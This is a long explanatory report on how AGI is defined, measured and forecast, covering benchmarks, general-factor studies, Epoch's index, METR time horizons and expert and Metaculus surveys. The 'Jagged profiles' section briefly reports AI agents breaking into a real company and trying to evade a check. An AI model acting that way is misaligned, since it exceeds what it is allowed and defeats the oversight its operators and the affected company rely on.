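A system that gets full marks on ARC-AGI-3 could still have two weaknesses. One is that it may be weak at continual learning, which means continuing to improve from experience after training ends without losing older skills. Astra learns a game by adding to its notes and stored reasoning, while the model's weights stay the same. Without those records, it retains nothing it learned about the game.

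A good employee is worth much more after six months than on the first day. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that language models had not replaced more office workers mainly because they did not improve in this way. He compared working with them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving written instructions to the next. Nobody would learn to play that way, however good the instructions were. Notes work for facts, such as which customer always pays late, but people find it hard to write down a skill like judging when an angry customer is about to leave.

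The other weakness is poor sample efficiency, meaning that the systems learn little from each example. A child hears very roughly 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, over 100,000 times as many. The comparison overstates the child's advantage a little, since children also learn by seeing and touching, and Llama 3 learned about far more subjects than any child does. But differences like these seem unlikely to account for a factor of 100,000.

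Those who believe in scale reply that the factor may not matter much, because a company can train a model once and then copy it. If a million people each need 10 examples to learn a skill, they need 10 million in total, while a million copies of the slow learner from the mushroom example can share one set of 10,000. Broad training also makes later learning faster. GPT-3 could attempt a new task after a few examples, and Astra needed about half as many actions as people did in games it had never seen. On this view, the expensive training gives a model the background that people get from evolution and upbringing, so it should not be counted again for every new skill.

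The harness results also give this side some support on continual learning. Keeping Astra's reasoning between moves raised its score from 62.7% to 99.9% without changing the model. Better memory software might similarly let agents work for months, and a company could train each new model on what its agents had learned. But a game is short, and remembering it from start to finish is far easier than getting steadily better at a job.

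Scale works best where developers can get the data in advance, such as by collecting millions of computer programs or inventing a million small games. No examples exist of a disease that nobody has caught yet, and a laboratory may be able to run only five experiments a year on a new material. If most of the remaining valuable skills are like programming, more data and computing may be enough. If many of them offer as little data as the laboratory's work, a system that needs 10,000 examples won't be able to learn skills that a person can learn from 10.

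Researchers could learn more about how efficiently a model learns by limiting its training data as well as hiding the test. Vakde did roughly this in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, training a small model from scratch on only about a thousand ARC puzzles, with the test answers hidden. Training took an hour and a half on one graphics card. The model solved 44% of the public ARC-AGI-1 test puzzles but only 7% of those in ARC-AGI-2, where the best large models now score above 95%. A small model that reached 95% under the same restrictions would be much stronger evidence of efficient learning than a perfect score from a model trained on most of the internet.

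## Whether machine intelligence can be measured on one scale

Each of ARC Prize's tests covers one kind of problem, so even a perfect score doesn't show how good a system is at everything else. Anyone who wants to call one system more intelligent overall than another has to combine results from many tests and decide whether a single number can represent them all. The early safety writers mostly assumed that intelligence was one quantity. Psychologists had been arguing about that assumption for a century, but they at least had solid evidence that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

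### Why people's scores go together

Charles Spearman, an English psychologist, reported in 1904 that people who did well on one test tended to do well on others, and suggested that a single underlying ability, which he called g, was responsible. The statistical version of his idea is the general factor, one quantity that explains much of the correlation between scores on different tests. To calculate it, researchers give the same tests to many people and find the weighted total that captures the most variation in their scores. If ten tests had nothing in common, the best total would capture only about a tenth of the variation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the general factor typically captures 40% to 60% in human data.

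The pattern is very robust. The general factors from sets of tests designed separately by different researchers correlate with one another above 0.95, and the factor predicts performance at school and work fairly well. The cause of the factor is much less certain. Spearman wrote of "mental energy", and later psychologists proposed faster or more efficient brains.

In 1916 Godfrey Thomson argued that the correlations could arise without any general ability. Suppose a mind has 100 small, independent abilities, and every test draws on a random 50 of them. Any two tests will share about 25, half of what each one uses, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. With ten such tests, a general factor accounts for 55% of the variation in scores, well within the human range, even though the mind has no general ability. Another theory is that the correlations arise because abilities help one another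 grow, as when a child who reads well finds it easier to learn mathematics.

IQ tests work whichever theory is right. MIT Technology Review's *IQ test result advanced AI machine matches four year old childs score* (2015) explains that an IQ test consists of a set of questions and a database of earlier results for comparison. An hour of puzzles can indicate a much wider range of abilities because those abilities are correlated in people. Someone who quickly sees how a number series continues will probably also be good at following an argument.

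### A program with an average IQ

A machine can have the tested skill without any of the abilities that usually come with it. *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes a program of about 960 lines that recognised a question by its stock wording and applied a fixed rule. For a number series, it checked a few common patterns, such as adding or multiplying by the same amount each time. For some word puzzles, it searched a word list for letters that would complete two words.

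The program averaged 96.27 on 12 tests, close to the human average of 100. Its scores ranged from 59 to 112.5, and it did worst on tests that relied on language and general knowledge. Sanghi and Dowe had not yet programmed it to handle pictures, number grids, compass directions or odd-one-out questions, so they gave it the average marks it would have earned by guessing. They also had to retype most of the questions in a form it could read.

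The program could do nothing else. An adult who scores 112.5 can usually hold a job, follow the news and learn to drive, but nobody could infer these abilities from the program's score.

In 2011 Douglas Detterman, editor of the journal *Intelligence*, offered to have new tests developed that would give a computer a real IQ score, but he doubted that anyone would take up the challenge soon. Dowe and Hernandez-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, replied that somebody had already taken it up in 2003. The 2003 program would probably have failed Detterman's new tests, because it depended on knowing the kinds of question in advance. But Detterman was wrong to think that a computer would need something like average human intelligence to do well on the existing tests.

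A language model can attempt nearly any question somebody can type, so its failure to generalise is much less obvious than that of a 960-line program. But its training text may have included the test, and its abilities may not correlate with one another as people's do.

### A common factor among AI models

Researchers can check whether machine intelligence can be measured on one scale by treating models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. The answer depends somewhat on which models and benchmarks they choose. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. But they studied only 29 models, and the factors were not independent. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives a correlation of 0.51 between comprehension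 and reasoning.

Larger samples have produced a strong general factor. Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) used 12 tests and found that one factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation. Krakauer gives the sample as 591 models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Both figures are higher than the range usually found in humans.

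The general factor could partly measure how much the developer spent, because training a larger model on more data improves it at almost everything at once. In Burnell and colleagues' data, comprehension had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. According to Krakauer, Ilić and Gignac thought that the scores were better described as achievement than as intelligence, because they resembled a person's accumulated knowledge more than an ability to handle new problems.

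Progress over time has a similar effect. Newer models do better than older ones at most tasks, so nearly any two benchmarks will correlate if the sample covers several years. Krakauer tried to remove this effect by subtracting each benchmark's upward trend. Among 19 models with results on five benchmarks, one factor captured 90% of the variation in scores before the subtraction and 77% after it. Models that scored unusually well for their date on one benchmark therefore tended to do so on the others.

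Krakauer thinks the factor has weakened as companies have started building models for step-by-step reasoning. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released after September 2024. The later group contained just four models, far too few to establish a decline, and he treats the result as provisional.

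He also removed the general factor from each score and examined the correlations between what remained on the five benchmarks. These were mostly negative, averaging −0.24, which he took as a sign of specialisation hidden beneath the general factor. But removing this factor is nearly the same as subtracting each model's average. The five remainders must then sum to about zero, so a model above its average on one benchmark must be below it on another. If the remainders all vary by the same amount, their correlations will average about −0.25 whatever the models are like.

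The pairs that stayed positive are more informative because they suggest two loose groups of skills, one of competition mathematics and doctoral-level science questions, and the other of school arithmetic and writing code.

### Epoch's index

The research organisation Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index to put AI models on a single scale of general capability, because individual benchmarks soon stop being useful. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, models tend to reach the top of a benchmark within one to three years, after which it can no longer distinguish between them. A model from 2023 and one from 2026 may therefore have no useful benchmark in common.

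The solution is to link the tests through models that took more than one. Suppose an old model and a mid-level one took an easy test, and the mid-level one and a new one took a hard test. The mid-level model's two results show how much harder the second test was, so the old and new models can go on the same scale. Epoch AI's *Overview* puts the number of benchmarks at 41.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

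$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

- $C_m$ is the model's capability, which becomes its index score.
- $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.
- $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply scores rise around that point.

The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a much steeper slope. When a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score goes from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Epoch estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together, from the benchmark scores alone. It then fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so the units are arbitrary, like degrees of temperature.

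Epoch AI's *ECI frontier trend* finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Non-reasoning models have improved by 6 points a year. The small reasoning model o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, and Epoch's later page on GPT-6 Astra lists a score of 167. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024 and says that this is consistent with a 40% acceleration in October 2024 in METR's time horizon, a separate measure based on how long tasks take people.

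Epoch AI's *FAQ* compares the index to an IQ test and claims that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* disputes this, arguing that modelling assumptions determine the size of each step, as they do with IQ. The essay seems right, because if Epoch had chosen a different S-shaped curve, models would probably have ranked in nearly the same order, but steps that are equal on the present scale might have been unequal. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the finding that progress has been linear.

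The same essay casts doubt on whether the two accelerations confirm each other. People choose and design benchmarks with current models in mind, so a change in what benchmarks test could affect both measures at once. Neither side can easily settle this without tests designed before 2024 that models have not yet mastered.

The index also assumes that one scale is enough. Its formula allows only one capability value per model, so it would produce a single score even if a model's abilities were unrelated. The justification for using one scale has to come from studies like Ilić and Gignac's. Epoch acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field.

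### Jagged profiles

The obvious objection to a single scale is that machine intelligence can be jagged. Some systems in 2026 were far above human level at some tasks and far below it at others. In July, OpenAI's agents organised hundreds of workers and broke into a real company, but never found out that the check they were trying to evade was switched off. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, received an official score of 7.8% that month on games that ordinary people learn in minutes.

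Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step cyberattack in April 2026. Three months later, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a benchmark based on a complex board game. Many people can get better at the game by playing it repeatedly, but the benchmark suggested that AI systems struggled to do so.

*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* adds people to Epoch's data and estimates four abilities for each test-taker instead of one. AI models had passed every group of humans on science knowledge, but human experts were still ahead on fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems.

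Jaggedness is compatible with a strong general factor, as an invented example with three models shows.

| | Mathematics | Coding | New board game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 30 | 2 |
| Model B | 60 | 50 | 4 |
| Model C | 80 | 70 | 6 |
| Typical adult | 20 | 5 | 60 |

Among the models, scores on any two of these tests are perfectly correlated, so one factor captures all of the variation. Yet every model is far better than the adult at mathematics and coding, and very poor at the board game, where none scored above 6. Factor analysis cannot detect this unevenness because researchers first rescale every test to have the same average and spread, which removes the original score levels.

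A strong general factor among AI models means that a model that beats another on a few tests will probably beat it on most. The factor doesn't measure how close either model is to a person. Adding the adult to the sample would break this pattern, because the hardest test for the models is the easiest for the adult. One scale therefore works tolerably well for ranking AI models against each other but badly for comparing them with people, which most definitions of AGI require.

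### Levels of AGI

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris, Shane Legg and colleagues, separates breadth from performance. Its grid has one column for narrow systems and another for general systems, which must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
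| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult | Voice assistants such as Siri | None |
| Expert | Better than 90% of skilled adults | Grammar checkers | None |
| Virtuoso | Better than 99% of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

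This scheme accounts for pocket calculators and chess computers, which can excel at their tasks without being general. It also avoids a yes-or-no verdict on AGI. The paper rated autonomy on a separate scale, from tool to independent agent, so a broad system that acted only when asked could still rank highly for generality.

The paper gave leading language models two ratings in its grid, Competent in the narrow column for tasks such as short essays and simple programs, and Emerging for general ability. Krakauer's summary mentions only the narrow rating, which makes the paper sound more dismissive of ChatGPT than it was.

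Jaggedness, or uneven performance across tasks, is a bigger problem for the grid in "Levels of AGI" than it may have seemed in 2023. A general system reaches a level by performing at that level on "most" cognitive tasks, but the paper did not fix a list of tasks or specify what share counts as most. Suppose a system beats 99% of skilled adults at 60% of the tasks and does worse than a beginner at the rest. It is a Virtuoso AGI if "most" means more than half, but the same results put it four levels lower, below Emerging, if "most" means 90%.

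### Ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets out a fixed list of mental abilities. It defines AGI as a system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a "well-educated adult". Its authors include Omohundro, who wrote about AI drives in 2007, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models.

Their list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which puts the general factor at the top, a small number of broad abilities below it and many specific ones at the bottom. They chose ten broad abilities and gave each 10% of the total. Physical skills and economic value do not count.

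| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The scores for individual abilities are more useful than the total. Most of GPT-5's 30-point gain came from reasoning, mathematics, hearing and reading, while long-term memory storage, an ability close to continual learning, stayed at zero. GPT-5 writes much faster than any person, but it got only 3 points for speed because it was slow at tasks such as reacting to an image or moving a mouse pointer.

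Hendrycks and colleagues warn about "capability contortions", in which a developer uses a system's strengths to compensate for its weaknesses. For example, an agent without long-term storage can reread a huge set of notes before every step. They think this takes a lot of computation and is unlikely to work for jobs that require weeks of accumulated experience. An employer may not care how the agent remembers things as long as it does, but a test that lasts an afternoon will overstate the agent's ability if the notes stop working after a few weeks.

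The standard is also higher than "well-educated adult" suggests. A score of 100% represents someone who has mastered every ability on the list, so many graduates would presumably fall short. The paper acknowledges as a limitation that its questions are in English and assume particular cultural knowledge.

### How much should a zero count?

The total depends heavily on the weights. GPT-5 would score 90% if only knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning counted, but about 28% if only working memory, long-term storage, vision and speed did. Equal weights are a reasonable compromise, but nothing in psychology shows that hearing matters exactly as much as reasoning, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be sensible.

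Even with equal weights, adding up the scores lets strength in one ability make up for complete failure in another. Fourati (2025) calls this assumption compensability in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*. If a system scores 100% on eight abilities and zero on two, its ordinary average is 80%, but its geometric mean (the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together) is zero.

Neither answer is satisfactory. An average of 80% makes the system seem nearly human, even if the two missing abilities are reasoning and memory. The geometric mean gives it zero, the same score as a system with no abilities at all. The geometric mean is also far too sensitive near zero, because raising both missing abilities from 0% to 1% would lift it to about 40%, while the ordinary average would rise only to 80.2%.

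Fourati tries to avoid choosing. He uses a family of averages

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

where $s_i$ is the score on one ability and $p$ controls how harshly the average treats weaknesses. At $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average, it approaches the geometric mean as $p$ approaches 0, and $p = -1$ is harsher still. He then averages the results over every value of $p$ from −1 to 1. GPT-4 gets 7% and GPT-5 gets 24%, compared with ordinary averages of 27% and 58% (he used a total for GPT-5 one point above the one in the table).

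GPT-5 scores zero for long-term storage, which makes its true geometric mean zero. He avoids this result by replacing zeros with a tiny positive number, and reports a mean of 16%. If he had used 1% as the minimum, the mean would have been about 39%. The size of this invented number therefore affects the final score, although it has nothing to do with what GPT-5 can do.

Fourati supports his measure by noting that GPT-5 scored 10% to 18% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which is closer to his figure of 24% than to 58%. This was probably a coincidence, because within about a year leading models scored above 90% on those puzzles but still kept almost nothing between sessions unless other software stored it for them.

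Hendrycks and colleagues had already written that a system with a total score of 90% and no long-term storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommended publishing the whole profile of scores alongside the total. This is better than publishing any of the averages alone, because the missing memory matters to people who want to replace an employee but not to people who use the system for ten-minute tasks.

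### METR's time horizon

METR avoids deciding which abilities make up general intelligence by measuring a system's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. An AI with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the AI itself may finish them in ten minutes.

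METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people doing them (or estimates the time where it has no human result). It then runs each model several times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

$$\text{chance of success} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the human time for the task, $h$ is the model's time horizon and $\beta$ is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the same S-shaped curve that Epoch uses, with human time in place of estimated difficulty. METR's scale therefore has a unit people understand, whereas nobody knows what one point on the Epoch index means in practice.

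A model with a one-hour horizon and a $\beta$ of 0.6 should succeed on about 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. It would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 12 minutes. Few employers would accept work that fails half the time, so the horizon can make a system sound far more dependable than it is.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
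| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (early version) | At least 16 hours |

The values up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). In March, METR corrected a modelling choice, which lowered the results for recent models by up to 20% but hardly affects the trend. Going from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours takes about eight doublings, or one every four and a half months over three years.

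METR's time horizon is also limited, because most of the tasks behind it have a clear goal and a result that a program can check, unlike much of what people do at work. A system could have a horizon of several days in software and still be unable to manage a difficult client for an hour. Using this measure avoids arguments about the word AGI partly because it leaves out most of the disputed abilities.

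METR has also nearly run out of difficult tasks. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), it warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task set. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs many tasks both shorter and longer than that. If the model passes nearly everything, the estimate depends on a handful of very long tasks, and one badly written task can change it by hours. METR therefore reports only a minimum time horizon for Mythos Preview.

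*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) suggests watching time horizons alongside private benchmarks and researchers' own accounts of how much AI helps them. The report, which language models largely drafted for the research organisation RAND, favours several imperfect signals over one definitive measure. That is sensible while systems' abilities are this uneven, though it gives up the convenience of a single scale.

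METR could add longer tasks, but they are expensive to make. Paying three skilled people $100 an hour to attempt each of 20 month-long tasks would cost nearly $1 million, and that would cover only measuring how long humans take. If horizons kept doubling every four months or so, models would go from 16 hours to a full working month in a little over a year, about as long as it might take to prepare the new tasks.

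## How the definition changes the forecast

One way to guess when AGI will arrive is to extend a trend line such as METR's, and an older way is to survey experts. Researchers have run many of these surveys but have seldom asked about the same thing. Two surveys can therefore give dates decades apart even if their respondents agree about what AI will be able to do and when.

### The first surveys

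At the 2009 AGI conference, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel asked 21 participants when a machine would reach four milestones: passing a Turing test, getting through third grade, doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize, and surpassing humans altogether. *How long until human-level AI?* (2011) reports that the median participant gave a machine even odds of passing the Turing test by 2040. Participants mostly agreed that the superhuman machine would not come before the others, but they agreed on little else about the order. Even people who went to AGI conferences, then, did not treat "human level" as a single milestone.

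Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, studied 95 predictions made since 1950 of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third of the forecasters expected it 15 to 25 years after they wrote. The experts' dates looked much like those of non-experts, and much like those in old predictions that had already failed.

The best-known survey of the period is *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), which Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller ran in 2012 and 2013. The 2025 date is from a recent reposting. They asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which they defined as a machine that could do most people's jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. The median respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, twelve years later than Legg's guess of 2028.

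The 2040 estimate does not represent the opinion of AI researchers in general. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, pointed out that only 29 of the 170 respondents were among the 100 most cited authors in AI, while 72 had attended an AGI conference. People who attend such a conference usually already believe that AGI can be built, and this group gave a median of 2040, compared with 2050 for the most cited authors.

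### Every task or every occupation

The cleanest test of how much wording matters comes from Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, and her colleagues, who have asked machine-learning researchers about human-level AI in two ways since 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first survey, which 352 researchers answered. The second was AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the third, which 2,778 researchers answered in autumn 2023.

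Some respondents gave dates for HLMI, defined much more strictly than by Müller and Bostrom as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." Others gave dates for full automation of labour, the point when, for every occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people. Both groups were told to "Think feasibility, not adoption", and could ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

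| Survey | Even odds of HLMI | Even odds of full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The two targets sound similar, and logically they should be close. In the earlier example of an economy where every job has ten tasks, AI could do 90% of tasks but only 35% of whole jobs. That gap disappears once AI can do every task. No job would then have a task left for a person, unless an occupation is more than its tasks.

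Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap, though they suggested several possible causes. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some people may have thought of occupations as physical and tasks as mental, or may have been thinking of adoption despite the instruction. The occupations group also answered other questions first. They gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated.

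The last of these seems the most likely to matter, because someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for automating all jobs. The largest group of answers (91) named jobs in computing and mathematics. AI researchers tended to expect work like their own to be automated last, but it was among the first kinds of work that AI changed. The instruction about disruption is a weaker explanation, since it would add 69 years only if a respondent expected a very long catastrophe.

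Readers of the survey also have trouble with its wording. In their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues describe full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although the survey told respondents not to assume this.

The date also depends on how the question is asked. Half the respondents named the years by which they thought HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. The other half gave the chance that it would arrive within certain numbers of years. Although both groups were given the same definition, the first group's answers put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. The published date of 2047 weights the two groups equally, and Grace and colleagues do not know which is more accurate.

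Between 2022 and 2023, the HLMI date moved 13 years closer and the date for full automation moved 48 years closer. The difference probably reflects how slowly the forecast for full automation rises, rather than a greater change of mind about occupations than about tasks. Researchers' average forecast for HLMI rises from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2047, or about 2 percentage points a year. For full automation, the same rise takes from 2037 to 2116, or about half a point a year, so the same gain in confidence moves the 50% date much further. At these rates, both shifts amount to roughly 25 points. AI Impacts published another survey in September 2026, with a median date of 2042.

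Whether a definition requires AI to do every human task or only most of them may change the forecast by decades. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 about the share of paid human tasks that AI could do. The median respondent gave even odds of AI being able to do 90% of them within 25 years and 99% within 50, so raising the threshold by nine percentage points doubled the median forecast.

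### A question with fixed criteria

A survey question can stay vague because nobody ever has to settle it. The forecasting site Metaculus scores its users on how well they do, so its questions need criteria that somebody can check. One of its most popular AI questions, which a user listed as Anthony opened in January 2020, began as *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested, and publicly known of?* It is now called *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020)

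The question originally described four tests that a typical college-educated person could easily pass, and required a single system to pass all of them.

| Criterion | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, which used text only | Disputed |
| Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas | Probably within reach of any leading model |
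| Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams | Score reached, but the limit on training is a problem |
| Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play | No accepted demonstration |
| Be one unified system, able to explain its answers and describe its progress in the game | Open until one system passes the rest |

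A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that a reader needs common sense to understand. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", a person knows at once that "it" means the trophy.

According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), the business-school professor Ethan Mollick claimed in February 2026 that systems had met all the criteria except the Atari game. He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT. His assessment is too generous in places. OpenAI reported that GPT-3 got about 78% on Winogrande, the schema set mentioned in the question, and that GPT-4 got 87.5%. GPT-4 scored well above the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics. But developers train large models on much of the public internet, which surely contains more than ten SAT exams. On a strict reading, nearly every leading model might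 therefore fail this test, however well it does mathematics.

In his list, he also credited three different models with one test each. A company that combined them would have something close to Muehlhauser's Kludge AI, which the requirement for a unified system was meant to exclude.

The Turing test is harder to judge. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that people took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute text conversations when it was told to act out a personality. A judge who knows language models well and has longer to talk would be much harder to fool. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), a LessWrong post, argued that this was the hardest of the four criteria because it was the only one in which somebody was trying to make the machine fail. The Loebner contest has not run since 2019, so nobody can simply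 enter a model for the prize.

The 1984 Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* is difficult for AI because a player has to make a long series of careful moves before scoring any points. Given how well GPT-6 Astra learned the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, the best agents of late 2026 can probably do this. But someone has to try it with a system that also passes the other tests, and no company has much to gain from testing its system on such an old game.

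This helps to explain why the forecast moved later while the models got better.

| When Metaculus showed the forecast | Median date for weakly general AI |
|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2051 |
| August 2025 | April 2027 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 |

The first date is inferred from a report in The Decoder, which said that the median, then January 2026, had moved earlier by about 25 years since early 2020. When that January ended, no system had met the definition. Between October 2025 and June 2026, the median moved eight months later, about as much time as had passed, so it stayed roughly two years away.

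A forecast behaves like this when people think an event is equally likely in any month. If there is a 2.85% chance each month that somebody demonstrates a qualifying system, the median date is always 24 months ahead. Each month without a demonstration pushes the date back by a month, even if nobody has become more pessimistic about AI. During those eight months, the time horizons METR measured grew from a few hours to at least 16 hours, but longer horizons on software tasks don't make anyone more likely to organise a Turing test.

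This does not explain everything. The median had already moved six months later between August and October 2025, far more than passing time can account for, and by October 2026 it had moved earlier again. In the October 2026 forecast, Metaculus users also put a quarter of the probability before 23 September 2026, which had already passed. Some of them may not have updated their forecasts. Others may think that the winning system already exists, because the question counts from the day when someone first publicly describes it, even if the judges only recognise it later.

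Metaculus has a second question, about the first "general AI system", with harder tests. Scott Alexander's essay on AI forecasting, *Through a Glass Darkly*, summarises them as expert-level questions on any subject, programming interviews, assembling a Lego set and another Turing test. In October 2026 the median forecast for this question was November 2030, more than three years after the median for weakly general AI. Either date could be quoted as Metaculus's forecast for AGI.

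The site's users also expected superintelligence about 28 months after weakly general AI. Counting from September 2027, that gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI. Medians can't simply be added together, and only 357 people had answered the question about superintelligence, compared with about 1,900 for general AI. Still, it would be strange for superintelligence to arrive before general AI, which suggests that forecasters' answers are not consistent across questions.

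### An expert panel and an automated coder

Some of the widest disagreements in 2026 are between people forecasting different things. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of a panel of experts that spring. The survey counted a system as AGI only if it did better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests.

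That assumption makes the date sound earlier than it is. An expert who held both median views would give AGI a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%) and would not reach 50% until later.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, focuses mainly on an automated coder, an AI that could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI company. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) predicted one around the end of the decade. That is about 20 years before the institute's date, but the two forecasts could both be right, because an automated coder might be useless as a lawyer or a therapist and so fail the institute's test.

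The two groups still disagree about how AI will develop. The AI Futures Project focuses on coding because it expects AI that can code to speed up AI research and so bring the remaining abilities fairly soon afterwards. Anyone who accepted both this argument and the project's date for the coder would think 2050 is much too late, even for the institute's demanding version of AGI.

### Forecasts that have come due

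Nobody can yet score a forecast of HLMI, but respondents to Grace's surveys also gave dates for 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry and writing a school essay. In 2023, Alexander checked the years in which the median expert of 2016 had expected each milestone to have a 50% chance of being reached. He found that six of these dates were too early and six were too late. He judged the experts' date of 2023 for AI writing a good high-school history essay to be exactly right.

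This makes the 2016 experts look very accurate, but their forecast for the essay milestone depends on which answers one uses. Alexander seems to have used only the answers of respondents who named years. Grace and colleagues combined these with the answers of respondents who gave probabilities and published a date of 2026, which would make the experts' forecast three years too late.

The experts surveyed in 2022 did much worse. Nine milestones arrived earlier than they expected and none later. They had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. Three had already happened when the survey went out. For instance, a program had beaten leading professionals at poker in 2019, but the median respondent expected this in 2027. ChatGPT achieved five more within about three months of the survey's end, though the experts had expected those to take four to ten years.

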